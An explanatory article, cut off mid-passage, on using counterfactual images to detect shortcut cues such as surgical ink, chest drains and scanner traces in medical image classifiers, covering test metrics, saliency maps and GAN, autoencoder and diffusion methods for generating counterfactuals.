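# Counterfactual explanations for detecting hidden shortcuts in medical AI

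## Shortcuts in diagnostic models and why test scores miss them

A counterfactual explanation of a medical image classifier is an altered version of a patient's image that shows what would have to differ for the classifier to reach another decision. Researchers use these images to find out which features a diagnostic model depends on, and especially whether it depends on features unrelated to the disease, such as ink on the skin or the make of the scanner. A model that relies on such features can still do very well on developers' usual tests because of what those tests measure.

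### Training and scoring a classifier

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for a diagnosis such as melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Developers train it on thousands of images, each labeled with whether the patient had the disease. In chest radiology, the labels often come from software that searches radiologists' reports, and some are wrong. During training, a program compares a neural network's scores with the labels and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what a melanoma looks like, so the network can use any pattern in the pixels that reduces the error.

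The classifier reports disease when the score is above a threshold and no disease when it is below. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but causes more false alarms. Developers therefore also report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

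The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) examined six models trained on X-rays paired with radiology reports. Two, MedCLIP and CheXzero, reached acceptable AUCs although their scores were all around 0.5, probably because the cases were still in the right order within that narrow range.

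A network with millions of parameters can memorise its training images, so developers measure its performance on images it has never processed. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) split patients in the usual way, with 70% in a training set, 10% in a tuning set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and 20% in a held-out test set. Internal testing uses held-out patients from the training hospitals, while external testing uses patients from hospitals that contributed nothing to training.

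### What a shortcut is

A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and a label that comes from how people collected the data, not from the disease. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change, and that a diagnosis should not rest on. Müller and Berens (2026) note in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that machine-learning researchers also discuss shortcuts under the names "confounders" and "Clever Hans behavior". Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*).

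Pen marks can become a shortcut because doctors sometimes mark a suspicious lesion before they remove it. Suppose that in one clinic's archive, 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles carry a mark. The rule "marked means melanoma" catches 90% of the melanomas and clears 90% of the moles, so it is right 90% of the time whatever the mix of the two. In a clinic that marks half of each, the same rule is right half the time. In a clinic that marks mainly its moles, it would do worse than chance.

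| Images on which the rule runs | Melanomas with ink | Moles with ink | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, training images | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Archive, held-out test images | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Clinic that marks half of each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Clinic that marks mainly moles | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.10 |

The images were split at random, so the held-out set contains inked images in the same proportions as the training set, apart from sampling error. A larger test set from the same archive would only make the 90% estimate more precise. A classifier that ignored the ink and judged 90% of lesions correctly would get the same score.

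Pathak and colleagues express the condition in terms of the whole image *x*, the cue *z* and the label *y*. A model can predict well from the cue alone as long as P(*y* | *z*) is close to P(*y* | *x*) in the training data, but it fails on a population where P(*y* | *z*) is different. A random split keeps P(*y* | *z*) the same in the test set as in the training set, so the test score does not reveal this failure.

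Real classifiers seldom rely on one cue, and when they combine a shortcut with a valid cue, internal test scores can lead developers to choose the version that does worse in the clinic. Suppose a classifier judges the lesion correctly 80% of the time, for melanomas and moles alike, and has an AUC of 0.80. If it also uses the ink, and gives ink more weight because ink is the better predictor in the archive, its AUC on the archive's test set rises to about 0.95, assuming ink and the lesion's appearance are otherwise unrelated. In the clinic that marks half of the melanomas and half of the moles, its AUC drops to 0.65, well below the 0.80 it would have reached using the lesion alone.

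### Four kinds of shortcut in real models

Hospital markers are the best-known shortcut in chest X-rays. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. The tokens differ between hospitals, and Zech and colleagues found that a network could use them to tell where an X-ray came from.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved in Europe as a medical device and found that, as the worked example suggests, violet surgical ink around harmless moles raised their melanoma scores.

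Some medical devices show that treatment has begun. A chest drain is a tube that lets air out after a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray shows that a doctor has already diagnosed the condition.

Scanners and acquisition sites leave traces in images even where no object is visible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the acquisition site of chest X-rays and the manufacturer of MRI scanners among documented shortcuts, and adds that networks can use cues that are not obvious to people.

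The 2019 skin-marking study also shows how the choice of metric can hide damage. It compared photographs of the same 130 lesions, 107 moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. With ink, specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as false alarms among the moles rose from 17 to 58. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink had raised scores for both moles and melanomas, so most melanomas still ranked above most moles, but many more moles scored above the threshold.

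### What external and subgroup tests can add

The obvious remedy is to test the model on data from another hospital. Zech and colleagues did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and in about 1% of the others. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Ranking patients by which of the two training hospitals they came from, without using the images, already gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each of those hospitals, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the same neural network scored 0.805 and 0.733.

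They then deliberately varied the spurious correlation. Each new cohort had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and the same overall rate of pneumonia. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The size of the external drop is uncertain because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the internal gain from the shortcut is clear.

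The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient from emergency-department X-rays without error, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was archived with black and white reversed. The investigators noticed this only afterwards, when they checked the images by hand.

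External testing exposes a shortcut when the cue's link to the disease is different at the new site. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so external testing can miss a model that relies on drains. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on such a cue may generalise well and still be of little clinical use, because the emergency patients who need the diagnosis do not have a drain yet.

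*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) exposed the problem with drains by breaking down the results of a widely used chest X-ray model. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. After labelling the test set for drains, the team found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, compared with 0.87 overall. Four in five pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly hid the model's weaker performance on untreated patients, whose lives may be at risk.

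Newer models have the same problem. Five of the six that Sourget and colleagues tested were better at detecting pneumothorax when a chest drain was present than when it was absent, on a metric that gives more weight to rare positive cases than the AUC does. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, they compare different patients. A pneumothorax without a drain may also be smaller or fainter, so a gap in AUC could come from harder cases or from the missing cue. Second, they require someone to have recorded the cue correctly. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained new output layers on top of MedCLIP and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But the drain labels for patients without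 pneumothorax came from another neural network, and when the team inspected five X-rays labelled as having no drain, three had one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but these errors are a reason to treat the small gap with caution.

Subgroup testing cannot reveal a model's reliance on cues that nobody has logged. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about properties of the image signal itself, which clinical records do not contain.

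Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024). This scoping review, a survey that maps the existing research on a question, covered 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024. It analysed 37 of them in detail, grouping their methods into those that detect shortcuts and those that reduce their influence. Those 37 papers all address shortcuts, so 37 out of 173 is not the share of diagnostic studies that test for them.

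### Saliency maps

When developers do look inside a model, they most often use a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influence the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, works backwards from the predicted diagnosis to the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a coarse grid, and estimates how much each part of the grid contributed to the score for that diagnosis. Software then overlays these estimates on the original image in warm and cool colours.

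Heatmaps can reveal a shortcut that sits in one place. In the skin-marking study, they linked the false alarms to the blue ink. An auditor who sees the warm colours on a pen stroke and not on the mole has reason to suspect that the model is relying on the ink.

However, the maps are not always faithful to the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, separates plausibility, how well a map matches what a clinician expects, from faithfulness, how well it reflects the model's computation. One check on faithfulness is to replace the trained parameters with random ones. This erases what the network learned, so a map that stays much the same cannot have been showing it. Li, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods with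 this check and others. Five failed the randomisation check on one dataset and two on another, and every method failed at least one check.

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap that highlights the lesion does not show which feature the classifier used, because the lesion's colour, texture and outline all occupy the same pixels. The heatmap could look identical whether the classifier responded to an irregular network of pigment, as a dermatologist would, or to a reddish tint that the camera gave to the whole photograph. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) give the example of a highlighted kidney, where the viewer recognises the organ but cannot tell whether the model's response has anything to do with its shape. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, likewise notes that a map marks important pixels without indicating which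 concept the model has learned from them.

Heatmaps work even less well for cues that spread across the image. When Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into a grid of 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough for the network to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A heatmap of such a cue highlights nearly the whole image, so it doesn't single out any region. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, cites an experiment in which participants used heatmaps easily when a single object determined an image's class, but less well when the class depended on properties of the whole scene.

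Masking part of the image is a cruder way to test which locations a model uses, and it has the same limit. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports that models trained on a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays still performed above chance with the clinically relevant region masked out. Models trained on full images even did better with that region hidden than with only that region visible. Usable cues evidently lie outside the region, but masking does not identify them.

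Heatmaps are especially poorly suited to skin images. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) explain that dermatologists think in terms such as "multiple colors of pigment", which overlap in space or extend over the whole picture. A counterfactual image avoids this problem by changing the picture itself. If the version that flips the decision has a paler lesion with the same outline and texture, colour is the feature to investigate. DeGrave and colleagues compared such images and found that skin-cancer classifiers were responding to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

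## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning through a legal debate about automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) asked what an organisation could usefully tell a person rejected by its algorithm. They proposed describing what would have had to be different for the decision to change, because a layperson can do little with millions of internal parameters. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if she had earned £45,000.

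*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces the reasoning behind counterfactual explanations to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Lewis conceded that closeness was the weak spot of his theory. It remains a weak spot when the "worlds" are images, because someone has to choose a formula for how far apart two images are.

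### The search for the smallest change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 of them. Let *x* be the reference image, *f*(*x*) the classifier's score for it, *y′* the score the auditor wants to see instead, and *x′* the altered image. Wachter and colleagues look for the *x′* that minimises

λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + dist(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target score, weighted by λ, and the second is the size of the change. If λ is too low, the sum is smallest when the image barely changes and the score misses the target, so the program raises λ in steps until the score is close enough to *y′*. The procedure resembles training, except that the program adjusts the image and keeps the network's parameters fixed.

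*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that is now common for images. It minimises dist(*x*, *x′*) while requiring that the classifier's decision flips and that *x′* belongs to the set of realistic images. No one can write down that set, so most methods use a generator, a second neural network, to keep the search inside it.

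### Requirements that pull against each other

Researchers usually want counterfactuals to have five properties. Validity means that the decision flips. Closeness means that the overall change is small, and sparsity means that it affects few features. Realism means that the counterfactual could pass for a genuine image. Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals, which should show different ways of flipping the same decision. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) adds actionability, meaning that the user can make the change. Loan applicants need this, but auditors can also learn from changes that no patient could make, such as removing a camera's colour cast.

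Closeness can work against sparsity. Bender and colleagues imagine a photo of a face that a classifier places on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the classification may be a faint adjustment to many unrelated pixels. A viewer would learn more from a larger change confined to the mouth.

Requiring closeness can also make a counterfactual less realistic. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. For one student, the closest counterfactual included a grade average of −1.6.

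Researchers disagree about how realistic a counterfactual must be for an audit. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, include realism in the definition of a counterfactual. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that clinical plausibility matters for simulating disease but not for auditing a model. If a small, medically meaningless alteration changes the model's output from "healthy" to "diseased", an audit should expose that flaw. They also worry that a generator trained to make convincing images adds changes of its own, which can be mistaken for part of the explanation.

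Both sides have a point, but a classifier's output for an unrealistic image may reveal little about how it will handle the next patient. Freiesleben notes that training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and that a classifier has to extrapolate everywhere else.

### One decision, several correct explanations

Suppose a skin classifier uses only the darkness of the lesion, *d*, and the pink tint of the photograph, *p*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a logit, 2*d* + 3*p* − 2.5, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If the logit is above zero, the score is above 0.5 and the classifier reports a malignant lesion. For a lesion with *d* = 0.8 in a photograph with *p* = 0.5, the logit is 1.6 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.6, so the decision is "malignant".

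To flip the prediction, the search must lower the logit by slightly more than 0.6. Here are three changes that reach the boundary, with the size of each under three measures of distance.

| Change | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes | Sum, each divided by the cue's usual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower *d* by 0.09 and *p* by 0.14 | **0.17** | 0.23 | 1.85 |
| Lower *p* alone by 0.2 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 2.00 |
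| Lower *d* alone by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **1.50** |

Each measure gives a different smallest change (in bold). Straight-line distance is smallest when both cues change a little. The sum of the changes is smallest with the sparser solution of altering the tint alone. The last column follows a recommendation by Wachter and colleagues to divide each change by the feature's typical deviation from its median, so that a change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. I assumed a deviation of 0.2 for darkness and 0.1 for tint, which makes lightening the lesion the smallest change.

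All three explanations are correct, but an auditor who receives only the last one will conclude that the classifier relies on the lesion and will miss the tint, which has the larger weight. The same thing happened with the law-school network. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would bring one student's predicted score down to the average. When they used plain squared distance, the search cut the student's grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. After they rescaled the features, it lowered the grade average only to 3.0 and cut the exam score from 39 to 34.

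The result of a counterfactual search also depends on where it starts. According to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), searches from two nearly identical inputs can find different counterfactuals, and a developer can train a model to exploit this.

A classifier may rely on a cue even if a counterfactual leaves that cue unchanged. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals changed the race of black students but never of white students, although the same network scored both groups. Generating several diverse counterfactuals helps. Bender and colleagues force each new counterfactual to take a different direction from the earlier ones. For a classifier of blond hair, this produced one image with darker hair and another with altered male or female features. Even so, they usually obtained only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image.

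A change that flips the classifier's decision on one image may not flip it on another. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) separates necessary reasons (features whose removal would change the decision, whatever replaced them) from sufficient reasons (new features whose presence would change it). Nearly all existing methods give the weakest kind of sufficient reason, which holds only if the rest of the case stays the same. In the two-cue example, lowering the tint to just under 0.3 is enough for the classifier to clear a lesion of darkness 0.8, but not one of darkness 1.0, which still has a logit of about 0.4 at that tint. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can both always return an answer made up of new features and guarantee that those features rule out the original decision in every case.

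### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, typically by changes too faint to see. Searches for adversarial examples and counterfactuals can use the same formula. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent.

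Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial image is "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought the difference was that adversarial work uses distance measures that tend to spread tiny changes over many pixels, and that the resulting images fall just outside the space of real images. They warned that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could characterise that space better.

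Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Some attacks change a single visible pixel, the sparsest possible change, and still explain nothing. Others still work after being printed and rephotographed, so they can hardly belong to an impossible world. Browne and Swift argue that explanations differ from attacks in meaning, because people use "income" as a concept but not the redness of one pixel.

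Freiesleben prefers a formal criterion, under which an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would still have counterfactuals, since one could alter a 3 until it became a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples.

This criterion can label an image adversarial even when it is the kind of image a shortcut auditor hopes to find. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a melanoma malignant, but switches to benign when enough of the image's pink tint is removed. The lesion hasn't changed, so the new decision is wrong, and the altered image counts as adversarial if the change is small. Browne and Swift's test, which is whether a person can see and name the change, works better for shortcut audits.

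A realistic image can fail that test as well. Bender and colleagues trained a copy of each classifier to imitate the original, starting from different random parameters, then checked whether counterfactuals that flipped the original's decision also flipped the copy's. On a dataset of tissue images in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, a method called DiME flipped 93% of the decisions, but only 44.6% of those flips carried over to the copy. Their own method flipped only 53% of the decisions, but all of those flips carried over. A flip that doesn't carry over still shows how the original classifier behaves, but it probably comes from a quirk of that network's parameters rather than a cue it learned from the data.

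### Comparing two real patients

If an auditor instead compared two unaltered photographs, one that the classifier labels malignant and one that it labels benign, the patients would differ in more than the suspected cue, as with the X-rays with and without chest drains.

Some methods fall in between. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) replaces regions of one image with regions from a second real image until the decision changes. Each replacement must show the same kind of part as the region it replaces. Most of the first image stays in place, so there are fewer differences to consider.

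### A claim about the model or about the patient

*CF-Seg* (2025) uses "counterfactual" for a different question: "What would this patient's scan look like if there was no disease?" Answering it requires assumptions about how disease affects the body, which researchers express in a structural causal model, a set of equations stating which variables affect which. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, call the result a causal counterfactual and use "image counterfactual" only for edits that need no such model.

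A healthy version of a diseased scan should lack every visible effect of the disease, including effects the classifier ignores. A counterfactual explanation need only change what the classifier responds to, even if that has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers also check the two kinds of image differently. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) evaluated its reconstructions of scans with artificial disease by how well their anatomy matched the true healthy scans, not by whether a diagnostic classifier changed its decision.

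*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) distinguishes a classifier's prediction, which is always an effect of the image, from the true diagnosis, which may be a cause of it. For example, melanoma changes how skin looks, and that appearance determines the classifier's score, so editing the photograph can change the score but not the disease.

Explanations of a classifier's prediction are easily confused with explanations of a patient's disease. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) illustrates counterfactual explanation with a sentence about a patient, "if I hadn't had these symptoms, I would not have this disease", but then describes methods that find the smallest change to a classifier's prediction. Wachter and colleagues avoid this confusion. Their counterfactuals describe what a belief depends on, whether or not the belief is sensible, as when someone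 trusts a person for being a Capricorn.

If changing only the skin around a lesion switches a classifier's output from malignant to benign, the edited photograph shows that the surrounding skin affected the decision. It does not show what the patient would look like without melanoma, since the lesion is still there. It is also not evidence that the lesion is benign or that such skin protects against cancer, and it does not settle the medical question of whether doctors should treat surrounding skin as a clue.

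### From a flipped decision to reliance on a cue

Auditors compare the counterfactual with the original to find the features a model relies on, as Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe. Written out in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. The classifier gave the two images different decisions.
2. The images differ in one cue and in nothing else that affects the score.
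3. The viewer has named that cue correctly.
4. The classifier responds to the altered image as it would to a real photograph with the same features.
5. The cue has a similar effect in other images.
6. Therefore the classifier relies on the cue.

Anyone can check the decisions by running the classifier. The other premises can all fail.

Edits often change several things together. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an existing method altered until a classifier called it a bulbul, another bird. The method had changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these changes, or some combination, could have flipped the decision. An edit can also include a change that has no effect on the decision. Freiesleben imagines a rejected loan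 applicant who is shown an alternative application that differs from the closest successful one only in gender. Gender had no effect on the decision, but she would think it did.

Sobieski and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because viewers with so many changes to choose from may settle on the one they expected. They propose letting the software alter only a region chosen in advance, such as the bird's head. This rules out the branch and the caption as causes of the changed prediction but, like a heatmap, doesn't show whether the head's colour or its shape mattered. It also helps little with a tint that covers the whole photograph.

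The premise about real photographs does not hold when the altered image changes the classifier's output through a quirk of the network, as appears to have happened with many of the flips in the tissue images.

Generalising from one image is risky even when the edit is perfect, because whether the decision flips depends on how close the image was to the threshold. In the two-cue classifier, lowering the tint by 0.2 always reduces the logit by 0.6, which is just enough to bring the original lesion to the boundary. For a lesion with *d* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, the same edit reduces the logit from 2.2 to 1.6, so the decision stays the same even though the classifier relies on tint just as much. An auditor who counts only flips would record reliance on tint for the first lesion but not for the second.

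## How software generates an image that flips the decision

A search that can change any pixel tends to end in an adversarial example, so most methods use a generator to keep the altered image realistic. The methods differ in what they need from the classifier, which determines who can use them. Many need its gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the network, which requires access to the network's parameters. Every step of the calculation must also be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its input. An auditor who can only submit images and read the scores needs a method that works from scores alone. None of the methods below change the audited classifier's parameters, but some require a new generator for each classifier.

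### Training a generator against the classifier

DeGrave and colleagues audited skin-cancer classifiers with a modified version of Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, a method Singla and colleagues published in 2020. The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images.

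In this method the generator takes a patient's image *x* and a target *c*, the range in which the classifier's score should fall. DeGrave and colleagues divided the scores into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For the top bin, the generator's output *G*(*x*, *c*) should be a version of the photograph that the classifier scores at about 0.95. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

*L* = λ_GAN · *L*_GAN + λ_rec · *L*_rec + λ_f · *L*_f

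- *L*_GAN measures realism. It is the average of −*D*(*G*(*x*, *c*)), where *D* is the discriminator's rating of how real an image looks.
- *L*_rec measures reconstruction. It is the average of ‖*x* − *G*(*x*, *b*)‖ + ‖*x* − *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *b*)‖, where *b* is the bin that the original image already falls in and the bars stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. If the target is the image's own bin, the image should come back unchanged. If the generator moves the image to another bin and then back again, the original should reappear.
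- *L*_f measures agreement with the target. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities, between the centre of the target bin and the classifier's score for the generated image. With a target of 0.95, a score of 0.5 costs about 0.49 and a score of 0.9 only about 0.02.

Researchers set the weights by judgement. The original method gave reconstruction a weight of 100 and the other two losses a weight of 1. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the reconstruction weight until they could see the alterations in skin images, and settled on 3.

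The most important change was to the discriminator. In the original method, the discriminator received the target score along with the image, and compared generated images with real ones that the classifier had scored in the same bin. Suppose most photographs with high melanoma scores contain a ruler, which the classifier ignores. Adding a ruler makes a generated image look more like the real ones in the top bin, so the generator learns to draw one. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on rulers.

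DeGrave and colleagues removed the target from the discriminator's input, so the discriminator compares generated images with real images of every score. Adding a ruler to an image generated for the top bin no longer makes it more convincing to the discriminator. Training still rewards the generator for changing features that move the score, while the reconstruction loss discourages other changes.

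To test this, they trained a melanoma classifier on images without red dots, so it was unlikely to depend on them. They then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generators' training data. The generator trained with the original discriminator still altered the dot when it changed the diagnosis, but the one trained with the new discriminator did not.

The demonstration covers only one simple artefact, and the new discriminator probably reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Every melanoma in that training data had a dot, so even a discriminator without access to the target could have learned to reject a melanoma that lacked one. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their generators may still change skin tone and lighting together.

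They also generated both a benign and a malignant version of each photograph and compared the two. If the generator blurs every image slightly, the blur appears in both versions and nobody mistakes it for a cue. They replaced the generator's original architecture because it lost fine details such as hairs. A counterfactual can't reveal a cue that the generator can't draw, and hair turned out to affect some of the classifiers.

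The method requires a working copy of each classifier because the loss *L*_f sends gradients through it at every training step. The team extracted two of the five classifiers from smartphone apps and rebuilt them in software that computes gradients. Another, ModelDerm, adjusts each image's contrast in a way that gives no useful gradient, so the team replaced that step with a smooth approximation. The rebuilt version's outputs had a correlation of 0.96 with the original's. Developers of several other classifiers declined to share their parameters, so the team could not audit those classifiers.

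The generators are also slow to train. Each took between a week and a month on one graphics card, and the team trained ten, one for each of five classifiers on each of two image collections. The winner of a melanoma competition combined 90 networks and ran each on eight versions of every image. Auditing it would have taken too much computing, so the team trained a three-network version with the same data and procedure and used that as one of the five classifiers.

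### Moving through a compressed version of the image

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a method designed to work with any existing classifier and avoid the difficulties of training GANs. It uses an autoencoder trained once, without reference to the classifier. An autoencoder has an encoder *E* that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code *z*, and a decoder *D* that rebuilds the image from the code. For chest X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels, the code had 4,608 numbers, about one for every 11 pixels.

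To explain a decision, the software encodes the X-ray and calculates how the classifier's score for the rebuilt image would respond to each number in the code. It then shifts the code along this gradient and decodes the result:

*z*_λ = *z* + λ · ∂*f*(*D*(*z*))/∂*z*  and  *x′*_λ = *D*(*z*_λ)

A positive λ should raise the score and a negative λ should lower it. The program computes the gradient once, then tries larger values of λ in either direction until the score has moved far enough. The resulting images form a short animated GIF in which the heart may shrink or a shadow may fade as the score falls.

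Changing the pixels directly along the gradient ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x* would be an ordinary adversarial attack. The decoder largely prevents this because it has learned to produce only images that resemble X-rays. Its success depends on the size of the code. With a large code, Cohen and colleagues got spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease. With a smaller code, the heart visibly changed size when they explained a diagnosis of an enlarged heart. When the code was too small, details such as the ribs disappeared.

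Compression also changes the scores before any edit. Cohen and colleagues passed 500 images for each diagnosis and classifier through the autoencoder with λ set to zero. Scores fell by 0.12 on average for images with the disease and by 0.04 for images without it. For one classifier, the average score of patients with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, fell from 0.54 to 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, many of those decisions would have flipped without any edit. Auditors should therefore compare the shifted image with the rebuilt one, not with the original. The drop also suggests that the classifiers used details the autoencoder cannot reproduce, so its animations cannot show them.

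The animations depend on what the classifier has learned. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the parameters in its layers with random ones, starting at the output end, heatmaps computed from the animations changed faster than those from three saliency methods. The animations also helped identify a possible shortcut. One of two radiologists who reviewed them alongside ordinary heatmaps was sure that the classifier sometimes reported a collapsed lung just because there was a chest tube.

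A latent shift changes many numbers in the code at once, so several features may change in the same animation. StylEx (Lang and colleagues, 2021) looks for features that it can change separately. *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted StylEx to chest X-rays. The method uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator has thousands of style coordinates, which are numbers that control aspects of the image's appearance. An encoder finds the coordinates that reproduce a patient's X-ray.

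After the StylEx generator is trained, a search program called AttFind changes one coordinate at a time across many images and records the average effect on the classifier's score. The search needs only the classifier's scores, but training the generator also requires its gradients. Images of 256 × 256 pixels had 3,040 coordinates, and the search took 12 hours. Atad and colleagues wrote a faster program, EigenFind, which combines the coordinates into a few main directions of variation and tests the top eight. It took five minutes and flipped the decision for 91–95% of images, depending on the disease, compared with 94–96% for AttFind.

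This method is fast, but a single direction can change several features at once. Radiologists examined ten healthy X-rays after shifts along the three most influential directions for each disease, and found at least two signs of the disease along every direction. In one example, the software altered a healthy X-ray so that the classifier labelled it as showing an enlarged heart, and the alteration also added a pacemaker.

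The classifier may well rely on pacemakers, as Atad and colleagues conclude. But their discriminator received the predicted diagnosis, the same setup that led to a misleading red dot in the skin experiment. Their search shows only that moving along the direction as a whole changes the score. If the heart also became larger along that direction, the pacemaker might have contributed nothing. To find out, an auditor would have to add the pacemaker without changing the heart.

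### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it has produced a new image. To make a counterfactual, software adds only some noise to a patient's image, so that much of its structure survives, then guides the denoising towards an image that gets a different decision from the medical AI.

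DiME was the first method to adapt guided diffusion to counterfactuals. As Weng and colleagues describe it, DiME works as follows, where *x*_t is the image at noise level *t*:

1. Add noise to the reference image up to a chosen level τ.
2. Fully denoise a copy of *x*_t, because the classifier needs a clean image to give a meaningful gradient.
3. Compute the guidance gradient, ∇ = λ_c∇*L*_c + λ_1∇*L*_1 + λ_p∇*L*_perc.
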